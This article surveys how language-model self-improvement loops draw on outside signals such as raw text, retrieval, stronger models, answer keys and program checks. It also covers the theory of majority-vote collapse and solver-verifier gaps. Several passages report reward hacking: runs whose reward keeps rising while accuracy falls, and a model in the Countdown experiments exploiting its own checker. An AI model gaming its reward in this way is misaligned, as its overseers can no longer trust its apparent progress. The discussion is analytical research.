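# External signals in language-model self-improvement: raw text, retrieval, stronger models and curated questions

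## What a self-improvement loop takes from outside

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then on examples of good responses to instructions (instruction tuning), so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Both stages rely on human work, and good work is expensive. It also gets scarcer as problems get harder, because even most experts can't write correct answers to the hardest questions. One way to address this is to have the model produce some of its own training material.

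In a self-improvement loop, a model produces its own training data or rewards and then learns from them. An external signal is any information in the loop that the model did not produce, such as a document, a label, another model's score or a program's output. In a closed loop, the model produces every answer, judgement and reward, though someone else may have supplied the questions.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines the field by automation. Once the loop is running, nobody has to annotate or correct anything, but teacher models, verifiers and reward models may take part. Under this definition, a small model that learns from a much larger model's verdicts is improving itself. The definition works as a boundary for a research field, but it is a poor guide to how far a model can get on its own. To judge that, one has to look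 at what goes into each step.

### One question through the loop

Someone or something has to supply even a simple question, such as how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It might come from a textbook collection, a document that a model has turned into a problem, or the model's own invention. When a model writes the tasks, its role is called the proposer, and the role that answers them is called the solver. One network can play both roles.

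The model then answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. Suppose five of eight attempts end in 46, the right answer. Two end in 52 because they count the multiples of 15 twice, and one ends in 47 because it includes 100.

The next step is to judge the attempts. A person may have supplied an answer key, or a short program could count the numbers. A stronger model could score the attempts, or the model could grade its own work. The model could also take a majority vote, treating 46 as correct because most attempts ended there. An answer chosen this way is a pseudo-label.

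In this example, the answer key and the vote give the same rewards, so they produce the same update. They differ only when the most common answer is wrong. If five attempts had counted the multiples of 15 twice, the vote would have rewarded 52 and penalized the correct answer. How much it hurts training to replace the answer key with a vote depends on how often such errors win the vote.

Finally, training updates the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that passed. Preference training, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

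The third method is reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards, or GRPO. It scores every attempt and compares it with the other attempts at the same question. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the central formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With five rewards of 1 and three of 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why many proposers get the highest reward for questions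 that the solver answers correctly about half the time.

The training method doesn't determine how much of the signal comes from outside the loop. DPO pairs can come from people, a separate judge or the model's own comparisons, and a GRPO reward can use an answer key or a vote.

### The fourfold list and what it leaves out

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built I-SHEEP, a system in which a model writes, scores and filters its own instruction data. They objected that most methods of this kind rely heavily on outside help, named four sources of that help, and cited early work for each.

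Instruction backtranslation uses raw text. A model reads a passage from the web and writes an instruction that the passage would answer, so the human prose becomes the answer and only the instruction is synthetic. Self-RAG uses retrieval, training a model to fetch passages while it writes and to critique its output against them. LLM2LLM is cited for feedback from strong models. It has a teacher model write new training examples similar to the ones a student got wrong. Two works are cited for high-quality questions. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), a model answered existing questions many times and trained on the reasoning behind its majority answers. Step-On-Feet Tuning repeats self-alignment over several rounds.

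The four items contribute very different things. Web text can supply facts the model lacks, along with answers a person has already written. A question only directs what the model practices. It doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct, and it often adds no new facts. Feedback from a strong model can include more than scores, since the teacher in LLM2LLM writes new examples.

One of the two inputs missing from the list is an executable check, a program, proof checker or simulator that tests whether an answer is right. People usually write the tests or rules it uses, but the scoring itself needs no person and does not depend on the model's own assessment of the answer.

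The other missing input is the small seed set. Self-Instruct, an early method for generating instruction data, started from 175 human-labelled examples. Dromedary, a related system, used 16 hand-written principles. Liang and colleagues treat both as relying minimally on outside input, and I-SHEEP starts from seed examples too. That description is fair with regard to cost, but the model sees samples from the seeds whenever it generates new tasks, so a handful of examples can influence the form and range of the whole training set.

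### An inventory of inputs

It is more useful to ask what an input does in the loop than what kind of material it is. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Who supplies the questions?
2. Where do the correct answers come from?
3. Who or what judges the model's attempts?
4. Where, if anywhere, does new knowledge enter?

The last question is the easiest to miss when a method is labelled "zero-data". In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which a single model proposes, solves and verifies, and so trains on data it synthesised itself. They accept that computation can make some of this data worth learning from, for instance because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but argue that lasting progress needs outside information, which the proposer should actively seek. This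 is a position paper, so it gives a reason to track new knowledge separately but does not measure how much a loop needs.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares R-Zero with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Both reward agreement with a majority vote, but R-Zero uses questions generated by a proposer, while TTRL uses test questions supplied by people. Comparing only the rewards would miss that TTRL receives a curated set of problems in exactly the domain of the test.

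Programs can also supply several parts of the loop at once. In Absolute Zero, a model proposes coding tasks, and a Python interpreter validates them and checks the solutions. In *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a library of programs before training begins. Each program picks some numbers, draws a chart or figure from them, generates a question about the picture and computes the answer from the same numbers.

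| Method | Questions | Correct answers | Judgement | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Human-supplied test questions | Majority vote | Match with the vote | Only what the questions contain |
| R-Zero | Proposer model | Majority vote | Match with the vote | None |
| Absolute Zero | The model, as coding tasks | Python interpreter | Python interpreter | Results of running code |
| A-RSI | Programs the model wrote | The same programs | Match with the computed answer, plus format checks | Results of running code |

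R-Zero, Absolute Zero and A-RSI are all called "zero-data". Absolute Zero and A-RSI use an interpreter or a program to determine which answers are correct, while R-Zero relies only on the solver's own majority answer.

### Inputs that papers leave uncounted

Some papers list many of their outside inputs. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) improves an AI agent by editing the prompts and rules around a model whose weights stay fixed. The paper calls its method "reference-free", meaning that the adaptation uses no answer key or official grader. It lists the inputs that the adaptation does use: task prompts written by the benchmark's creators, descriptions of the available tools, records of the agent's own runs, and verdicts from a language-model reviewer.

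Other inputs come so early in training that such lists rarely include them. Pretraining is the largest, followed by instruction tuning. An experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much instruction tuning can matter. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks whose answers can be checked.) The models played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must find an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and then checked their own answers when given a verification prompt.

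The researchers ran this loop on a small pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and on its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model began above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final score, and rose past 80%. It also learned under both verification prompts the team tried, while the base model learned under only one. So although the loop took no answers from outside, its results still depended on earlier instruction data and on how the researchers worded the verification prompt.

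Terms like "self-supervised" and "unlabelled" can also hide outside inputs. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) presents a "self-supervised" method whose instructions came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The paper argues that "self-supervised" refers to the outputs and labels, and reports that plain fine-tuning on the generated data barely helped. That result is decent evidence that the instructions alone do not explain the gain, but it does not show whether the method would work with instructions from a weaker source. The main experiments in *Better, Faster* (2026) assume correct answers for a dataset that the paper calls unlabelled. An appendix uses majority-vote labels instead and reports slightly lower results.

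Researchers also use labelled test sets to choose among checkpoints, the saved models that training produces, and to set the filter threshold, the amount of data and the number of rounds. Liang and colleagues set the last three for I-SHEEP by looking at benchmark scores. Labels used this way don't update the model's weights, but they still help determine which model the paper reports.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measures the benefit of using validation data to choose a checkpoint in ordinary fine-tuning. With the full validation budget, two selection rules beat the usual validation-loss rule by 0.71 and 0.85 percentage points, but whether they beat simply keeping the last checkpoint remained unresolved. These gains are small, but the choice of checkpoint probably matters more in a closed loop, because such loops can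 suffer training collapse, in which true accuracy falls while the training reward stays high or keeps rising. A researcher who can see labelled scores can notice the fall and stop near the peak. In A-RSI, by Liu and colleagues, the rule for when to bring in fresh tasks uses only training logs, never validation or test scores.

### Two classifications, and where they disagree

*J-Zero* (2026) sorts these methods into three groups by starting material: external tasks and labels, external seed resources, and "data-free" methods. Two other schemes give more detail about the source of the reward, and they describe the field quite differently.

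He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels into intrinsic and external ones. An intrinsic reward comes from the model alone, for example from its confidence in its own words or the agreement among several attempts, as in a majority vote. An external reward comes either from unlabelled text, where the next passage of a document shows whether a prediction was right, or from tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check, as when a compiler runs a program. They make this distinction because they find that intrinsic rewards lead to sharpening, in which a model becomes more likely to give the answers it already favoured.

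Yang and colleagues instead built a ladder with five levels, which tracks how much continuing human work the loop needs:

- **L0:** people provide an answer, preference or judgement for each training example.
- **L1:** people's criteria go into a reusable judge, which can then score many examples.
- **L2:** rewards come mainly from elsewhere, such as the model's confidence, agreement among samples, an available reference or the outcome of running something. The tasks still come mostly from outside.
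- **L3:** tasks or environments also change during learning, while people set goals, limits and starting conditions.
- **L4:** tasks, rewards and model adapt together, and people keep control of the overall intent, safety limits and independent audits. The authors treat this level as an ideal.

An answer key belongs to L0 even when a program checks answers against it, because every new question needs a new key. The levels describe sources of supervision, so one training pipeline can span several of them.

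The two schemes treat DeepSeekMath-V2 and majority voting differently. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes mathematical proofs and learns from a verifier model's assessment of them. He and colleagues class its reward as external, along with those from compilers and formal proof checkers. The ladder places it at L1 because the verifier applies human standards of correctness and rigour. He and colleagues class majority voting as intrinsic, the type of reward they expect to stop producing gains. The ladder places it at L2, one level further from human supervision than DeepSeekMath-V2.

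Both placements are correct. A higher level means less recurring human labour. Yang and colleagues state that the ladder does not measure capability or reliability, so L3 does not mean "better than L2". R-Zero belongs near L3 because it generates its own questions, but its reward is the same majority vote.

A model that checks its own answers is harder to classify. He and colleagues class the Countdown experiment as external because it exploits the gap between solving and checking. Their description of the set-up is somewhat unclear. They mention a ground-truth scoring function in the reward computation, but elsewhere they describe the model's own verdict as the training reward, so the ground-truth function was more likely used for measurement. If so, the model both wrote and judged the answers, and only the puzzles came from outside.

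Their choice has some merit. Self-checking reached higher accuracy than a reward for confidence, so the model's verdicts evidently drew on something that its confidence did not capture. But they argue for external rewards in general on the grounds that such rewards are independent of the model. A compiler, for example, does not become less accurate when the model changes. A model that grades itself lacks this independence. In the Countdown runs, the verdicts' agreement with the truth dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, then recovered and settled above 0.5. An exact arithmetic check would have agreed every time. A self-check is therefore internal under the definition of an external signal, even if it is useful.

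### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical result holds for every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has trained yet. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues for majority-vote training assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes and that each update makes that answer more likely. They tested both assumptions empirically, but the proof doesn't cover a run in which the leading answer changes. A theorem of this kind also can't establish how often a given model's majority answer is right, which determines whether convergence helps.

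Most papers report one system's results before and after self-improvement. This can establish that the whole package raised a score, but not which ingredient was responsible. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which even random rewards, or rewards for formatting alone, improved some models. Liu and colleagues point out that a score can also rise because more answers finish within the length limit, so for A-RSI they counted those cases separately from corrected mistakes.

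A side-by-side comparison is more informative, provided the versions share a starting model, a computing budget and a test procedure. In A-RSI, the model's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.77 to 61.05 over eight stages of training. At the sixth stage it scored 60.40, while a version that kept training on the old tasks scored 58.35. About 0.6 points of the gain up to then would therefore have come from continued training anyway, and about 2 points came from replacing the tasks. Such controlled comparisons are uncommon across different signals. Yang and colleagues note that researchers seldom compare intrinsic rewards with verifier-based ones under equal computing power, data access and limits on answer length.

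The most direct way to test the value of a signal is to withhold it. He and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same set of about 17,000 maths problems, once with the answer key and once with majority votes. The two runs scored about equally on three competition benchmarks for a while, but later the majority-vote run declined even as its reward kept rising. If the researchers had stopped early, they could have reported that the answer key was unnecessary. Both runs also started from a pretrained model and used problems that people had collected, so the experiment measures what the answers contributed but not what the questions did.

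## What theory says a model can gain from its own judgements

He and colleagues also worked out mathematically how majority-vote training can make a model worse even as its reward keeps rising. Their proof follows one question through repeated rounds of training. Under certain assumptions, the model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote.

### How a vote turns into certainty

The proof starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from a reference copy of the model:

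maximise: expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rearranging the objective turns it into a constant minus β times the divergence between the model and one particular distribution. The best the model can do is to match that distribution:

new probability of a response = reference probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

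Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under majority voting, a response earns 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The update therefore multiplies every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and every other response by 1, before rescaling. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, each update multiplies p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

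Suppose β = 1 and a model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other answers the remaining 25%. The table shows two ideal updates, with each round using the current model as its reference.

| Reward | Answer | Start | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Wrong | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Majority vote | Right | 30% | 17% | 8% |
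| Answer key | Wrong | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| Answer key | Right | 30% | 54% | 76% |

The damage also gets harder to repair as the right answer becomes less likely. When the right answer has a probability of 30%, a batch of eight attempts contains it at least once 94% of the time. At 8%, this falls to a little under half. If an answer key were introduced at that point, most batches would contain no correct attempt to reward.

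If the updates continue, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. Once it is close to 1, each ideal update multiplies the remaining distance by about e^(−1/β). The different ways of reaching the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the updates don't favour better reasoning for it.

The most important assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues expect this to hold when the number of attempts is large enough. With only eight attempts in the example above, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one about 24% of the time. If that happened in the first round and the right answer won the vote, an ideal update would raise it to 54% and cut the wrong one to 30%. Later votes would then tend to favour the right answer. Luck in the early rounds can therefore decide which answer the model ends up favouring.

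The other stated assumption is that every update makes the majority answer more likely. Even then, the answer's probability may not approach 1. It could rise through 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on without ever passing 0.7. Real training also takes a single small step each time instead of the full ideal update, so the theorem's rate is best read as the rate for ideal updates.

The result also depends on updating the reference as the model changes. If the reference remained the starting model, the optimum in the example would stay at 69% however long training went on. However, He and colleagues found that tuning this penalty and other settings mostly changed when accuracy fell, not whether it fell. The theorem also treats each question separately, whereas in a real run an update on one question can change the answers to others.

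### When judging is easier than answering

A majority vote compares only final answers. A model can also read and grade each attempt, which should help if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this advantage by the generation-verification gap. This is the accuracy of a model's attempts after the model filters or reweights them by its own scores, minus their accuracy before.

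Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a question are right, and 52% of the attempts it grades highly are right. The gap is 12 percentage points. The relative gap is 20%, which is the gap divided by the 60 points left for improvement. Fine-tuning on the highly graded attempts raises accuracy by at least the gap, minus any error in how well the new model imitates them.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They drew 128 attempts per question and had the model score each attempt once. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the weakest models gained nothing with nearly all grading methods, including Llama-2 7B, which did solve some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a score. With some grading methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used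 in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

The paper reports an exception to the pattern for small models. The half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 had a gap of 3.39 points with a simple "correct or incorrect" check and a well-chosen threshold. So the gap depends partly on the grading method, and a failure with one prompt doesn't show that a model can't judge.

The gap depends on the task as much as on the model's size, and a model may be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. Checking a completed 4-by-4 sudoku takes only a few simple rules, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 had a gap of about zero. The 72-billion-parameter version had a gap of 16.99 points, although it solved only 8.82% of the puzzles unaided. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size at which a gap appears has probably fallen since.

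On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the gap stayed below one point at every size, even though the largest Qwen-2 answered 41.45% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking its own answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate that explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could judge whether a statement of it was correct. The models consistently learned to verify facts before they learned to generate them. They also kept the ability to verify them for longer when training moved on to unrelated facts.

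The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while the models in *Mind the Gap* had to choose among their own attempts. A model that can recognise the right answer but never generates it cannot select it from its own attempts. Outside material that supplies candidate answers could let the model use that ability.

Davidson and colleagues also found that when they changed the answer to a fact and trained models only on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Such a model could not use its own judgements to remove outdated answers.

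Even where a gap exists, it doesn't last. Song and colleagues ran several rounds of self-improvement on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right, rose for small k and fell for large k. The models got better at giving answers they already produced often, while rare correct answers disappeared, much as the right answer does in the worked example.

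### Predicting where the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict how far this process can go. They track two kinds of uncertainty, each based on how improbable the model finds a response. Solver uncertainty, Us, applies to an ordinary response, and verifier uncertainty, Uv, to the response the model picks as its best. Lower values count as better. The difference, G = Us − Uv, drives learning:

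dUs/dt = −a·E  
dUv/dt = −c·E  
E ≈ k·G − b

Here t counts passes through the training data, E is the driving force, and a and c set how fast the two uncertainties fall. The model assumes that a is larger than c, so the solver catches up. The constants k and b describe a straight-line approximation of the force. Solving the equations gives an exponential approach to a limit:

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k)·e^(−k(a−c)t)  
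final Us = starting Us − a·(G₀ − b/k) ÷ (a − c)

For example, suppose solver uncertainty starts at 1.0 and verifier uncertainty at 0.6, with b = 0 and a twice c. Both end at 0.2, which closes the gap, and by this account the model can then improve no further on its own.

Sun and colleagues adapted the equations from the physics of potential energy instead of deriving them from how neural networks learn. The curves fit the uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, very well over ten passes. But many processes that level off look exponential over ten points, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism.

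Oddly, the formula for the limit also implies that a solver can finish better by starting worse. If the solver in the example started at 1.2 instead of 1.0, with the same verifier, it would finish at 0, because a larger gap produces more learning. This holds only if a and c stay the same. Researchers estimate those constants from each run, so the formula is a poor guide for comparing different models.

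A more basic problem is that lower uncertainty counts as progress under these equations, but a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the worked example, the model becomes more certain as it gets worse. Accuracy did rise in the paper's experiments, for instance from 30.31% to 45.08% for Phi-4-mini on MATH training questions. Still, the predicted ceiling is on confidence, and it tracks ability only while confidence and accuracy move together.

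Sun and colleagues then added a limited number of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. In their equations, outside answers reduce verifier uncertainty, which widens the gap again. An approximate solution depends only on the total amount of outside data, not on when it arrives. To test this, they supplied all the answers in the first pass, spread them evenly, or held them back until the eighth. The table gives accuracy on the training questions, in per cent.

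| Model and benchmark | No outside answers | Early | Spread evenly | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 45.08 | 46.33 | 46.56 | 45.83 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 88.53 | 88.54 | 88.44 | 88.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 49.16 | 53.48 | 52.74 | 51.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 88.66 | 88.26 | 88.23 | 87.19 |

Timing made little difference for Phi-4-mini, but the outside answers hardly helped it. They gave a sizeable benefit only to Llama on MATH, where the average gain was 3.35 points and early answers beat late ones by 2.17 points. The claim that timing doesn't matter is therefore weakest in the case where outside answers helped most.

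On GSM8K, Llama did slightly worse with the outside answers. It had already reached 88.66% by itself, and the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, scores 91.18%, so Llama had little to gain from it.

### Detecting when a loop has stopped learning

The solver-verifier model predicts a limit to self-improvement from the shape of a curve, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, look for one in the training data. Their measure, learnable information gain, estimates how much information each round of self-generated data adds to the previous round.

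After each round, they fine-tune a small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. This proxy then scores the data from that round and from the next by how hard each text is to predict. The gain for round t is:

C(t) = average difficulty of round t − average difficulty of round t − 1

If the proxy finds the new texts no harder than the ones it trained on, the new round probably repeats familiar patterns. For a proxy that fits the earlier round perfectly, the measure has an exact meaning. The average difficulty of the new data equals its entropy (its unpredictability) plus its KL divergence from the old data. The average difficulty of the old data is just its own entropy. Subtracting gives:

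C(t) = KL(new ‖ old) + entropy of new − entropy of old

The measure is zero when two rounds are identical, but it can also be zero when they differ, because if the data shift while becoming less varied, the fall in entropy can cancel the divergence. It also doesn't account for truth. Novel mistakes score as well as novel insights, so the measure is more useful for detecting exhaustion than for tracking progress.

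The early results in that role are good. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero, which learns from majority votes, for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. C(t) reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by the end. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model had lost correct solutions as well as become less likely to choose them.

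ATRI stops training when C(t) stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Across six methods, C(t) crossed this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The stopping rule needs no labelled data. It raised average accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, within 0.83 points of the checkpoint with the best test score.

ATRI also gives more weight to unfamiliar samples within each round, but its stopping rule improved results more. The stopping rule alone raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.18 to 52.49, and the weighting added another 1.06 points.

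When the loop has run dry, the same idea can guide the choice of outside data. ATRI splits the model's recent work into correct and incorrect answers and trains a separate proxy on each. It then scores an outside sample:

directional score = difficulty under the "correct" proxy − difficulty under the "incorrect" proxy

A positive score means the sample looks more like the problems the model gets wrong. ATRI adds it only if it is also harder to predict than the previous round's average, which screens out material the model has already learned. This outside phase raised the mathematics average by a further 2.12 points, to 55.67. With the same number of samples, the directional score did better than random choice, difficulty alone or novelty alone.

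One weak point is the split into correct and incorrect. Self-generated questions have no answer key, so the sorting presumably relies on majority answers. If a model was confidently wrong about a topic, this method would mark its errors as correct, and the score would steer the model away from the material it needed most.

### Does a closed loop add any information?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make a more general argument that self-improvement must run out. They base it on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information the data carry about their source. Information here means mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

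In a closed loop, the current model generates data, and the next model learns from those data. Nothing else connects the next model to the truth about the task, so:

information(truth; next model) ≤ information(truth; current model)

Random sampling makes the attempts more varied, but it carries no information about which attempt is right. An external signal changes the limit:

information(truth; next model) ≤ information(truth; current model) + what the signal reveals that the model doesn't already hold

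Li and colleagues call a loop with such a signal "information-open". The extra term is only an upper limit on what the signal can contribute, since training may fail to use it.

They also describe what can go wrong without one. In their unpublished work, a model judged whether responses met requirements that it had to infer, then trained on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them over successive rounds until it rejected nearly all of them. Each verdict looked reasonable on its own, so the drift could not be detected from inside the loop.

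Their remedy is a stable reference, such as a frozen judge. If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, it can preserve what that model held but never add to it, because everything in the loop still comes from that model. A frozen judge from elsewhere could add something. So could a set of human-written questions, because the choice of questions shows what the task involves, even without answers.

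The theorem is correct, but Li and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they write that synthetic data improve a model only if the loop is open. The inequality limits information, which is different from accuracy. A model that answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would have zero accuracy but complete information about the right answers, since flipping each of its answers would reveal them. Through sharpening, a model that gives the right answer in five of eight attempts can learn to give it every time without receiving any new information.

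Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) introduced the sharpening account in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They raise the same objection and answer that the gain is computational, because a model may contain a good answer that is hard to find. Suppose a model starts a response with word A 60% of the time and word B 40%. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 30%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. A model that picks the most likely word at each step starts with A and misses the most likely complete response.

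No known method efficiently finds a model's most probable full response in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model can therefore generate many responses, keep the one to which it assigns the highest probability, and train on it. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Their guarantee for fine-tuning requires good responses to be probable enough to appear among the samples. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can relax that condition.

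Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power. A learner with unlimited power would gain nothing from being shown the consequences of a set of rules, because it could derive them all instantly. Real learners can't, so they learn something from seeing the consequences worked out. The paper's measure, epiplexity, captures the structure that a limited learner can extract from data and excludes unpredictable noise. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task.

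*From Entropy to Epiplexity* doesn't refute the inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that the inequality sets an overall ceiling, and that more computation can bring a finite procedure closer to that ceiling but not past it.

A favourite example on this side is AlphaZero, the game-playing system that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human games. It shows that a great deal of skill can come from a few simple rules. But a program applied those rules and determined who had won, which gave AlphaZero a perfect external judge. Its success is therefore weak evidence about a language model that has to judge itself.

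### Reaching a fact and learning a fact

How much a closed loop can gain therefore depends on how much the model already holds but fails to use, which for facts is a large amount. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text leading up to the fact and asking for the missing piece. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it directly and in reverse, with different wordings.

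The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations: the extra text gives the model more room to compute, and mentioning related facts helps it recall the right one. All these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers use heavily in pretraining, so models have probably stored a smaller share of obscure or private facts.

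A model in a closed loop needs both the knowledge to answer a question and the ability to recognise which answer is right. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training set, so the models couldn't pass by memorising. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.15% to 46.39%. The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts, so training had made those answers more likely to come first.

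A majority vote over 32 attempts by the original models gave only marginal gains on the same kind of question. The right answer was often among the attempts but seldom the most common one, and majority-vote training reinforces errors in that situation. In this case, the answer key brought out knowledge the model already had.

Some closed loops do bring out latent ability without outside help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on unfiltered text that the models had written without a prompt. A small Qwen2.5 model improved in reasoning, mathematics and code, though its largest gain on GSM8K soon faded. Ordinary web-style text did not produce the same gains. This is a counterexample to the claim that only open loops can improve a model.

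The same procedure did not improve a small Llama model's mathematics, and it made the model's code worse. The Qwen2.5 model also improved less when trained on text from a larger, more capable Qwen3 model than when trained on its own text. Both results suggest that the training amplified abilities the models already had from pretraining but couldn't supply missing ones.

Self-training can't teach a model facts that it never stored and can't derive. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the models in *Beyond Reasoning* answered correctly only about 4–5% of the time, even training with an answer key brought no real improvement. A model can still gain some new knowledge through computation alone, such as a theorem that follows from known axioms, provided that it can tell a valid proof from a flawed one. But it can't learn the result of yesterday's election this way, because the result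 doesn't follow from anything the model already holds.

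## Raw text and retrieval as the source of tasks and answers

A newspaper article could give a model the result of yesterday's election, but it doesn't come with a training question or a way to score the model's answers. Methods that learn from unlabelled text (text nobody has annotated for training) have to create both. Some use a fixed collection of documents, while others give the model a search engine and let it choose what to read.

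### Writing the question for an existing answer

The oldest of these methods is based on a technique from machine translation, in which a model produces the source sentence for a sentence that a person wrote in the target language. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) applied this technique to instructions by having a model write the instruction that an existing text would answer. For example, a web page about removing wine stains can become the answer to "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"

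*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes the original procedure in more detail. The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on a seed set of instructions and responses to predict the instruction from the response. They then extracted responses from ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages, using carefully constructed HTML parsing rules. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same seed data to predict the response from the instruction, scored each pair of generated instruction and extracted response on a five-point scale, and only pairs that scored 5 entered the training set.

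Without this filter, training on the pairs gave poor results, because the web text varied in quality and some of the generated instructions were bad. The filter mattered more as the amount of data grew. With it, the final model, Humpback, ranked first on the Alpaca leaderboard of instruction-following models among those that had not learned from a stronger model's outputs.

The filter used the model's own judgement, but the candidates came from people. This is better than having the model choose among its own attempts, since models can often recognise a correct fact before they can produce it, as Davidson and colleagues found.

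### Rewarding the prediction of the next words

In pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled text by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Three methods from 2025 have the model write out its reasoning before it predicts, and use the original text to determine the reward. He et al. class this reward as external.

Suppose a passage says that a train leaves at 9:40, that the journey takes 85 minutes, and that the train therefore arrives at 11:05. The training program shows the model everything before the arrival time. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the model earns a reward if its prediction matches the next token in the text. RLP instead rewards information gain, or how much the reasoning improved the prediction. In simplified form:

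reward = log₂(probability of the true next token with reasoning ÷ its probability without reasoning)

If we treat "11:05" as one token, a calculation that raises its probability from 10% to 60% receives a reward of about 2.6 bits. A faulty calculation that lowers it from 10% to 5% receives −1 bit.

The two rewards differ most on easy words. RPT gives a model full reward for a word it would have guessed without reasoning, while RLP gives almost none. Neither method can teach much from a word that no reasoning could predict, such as a stranger's surname.

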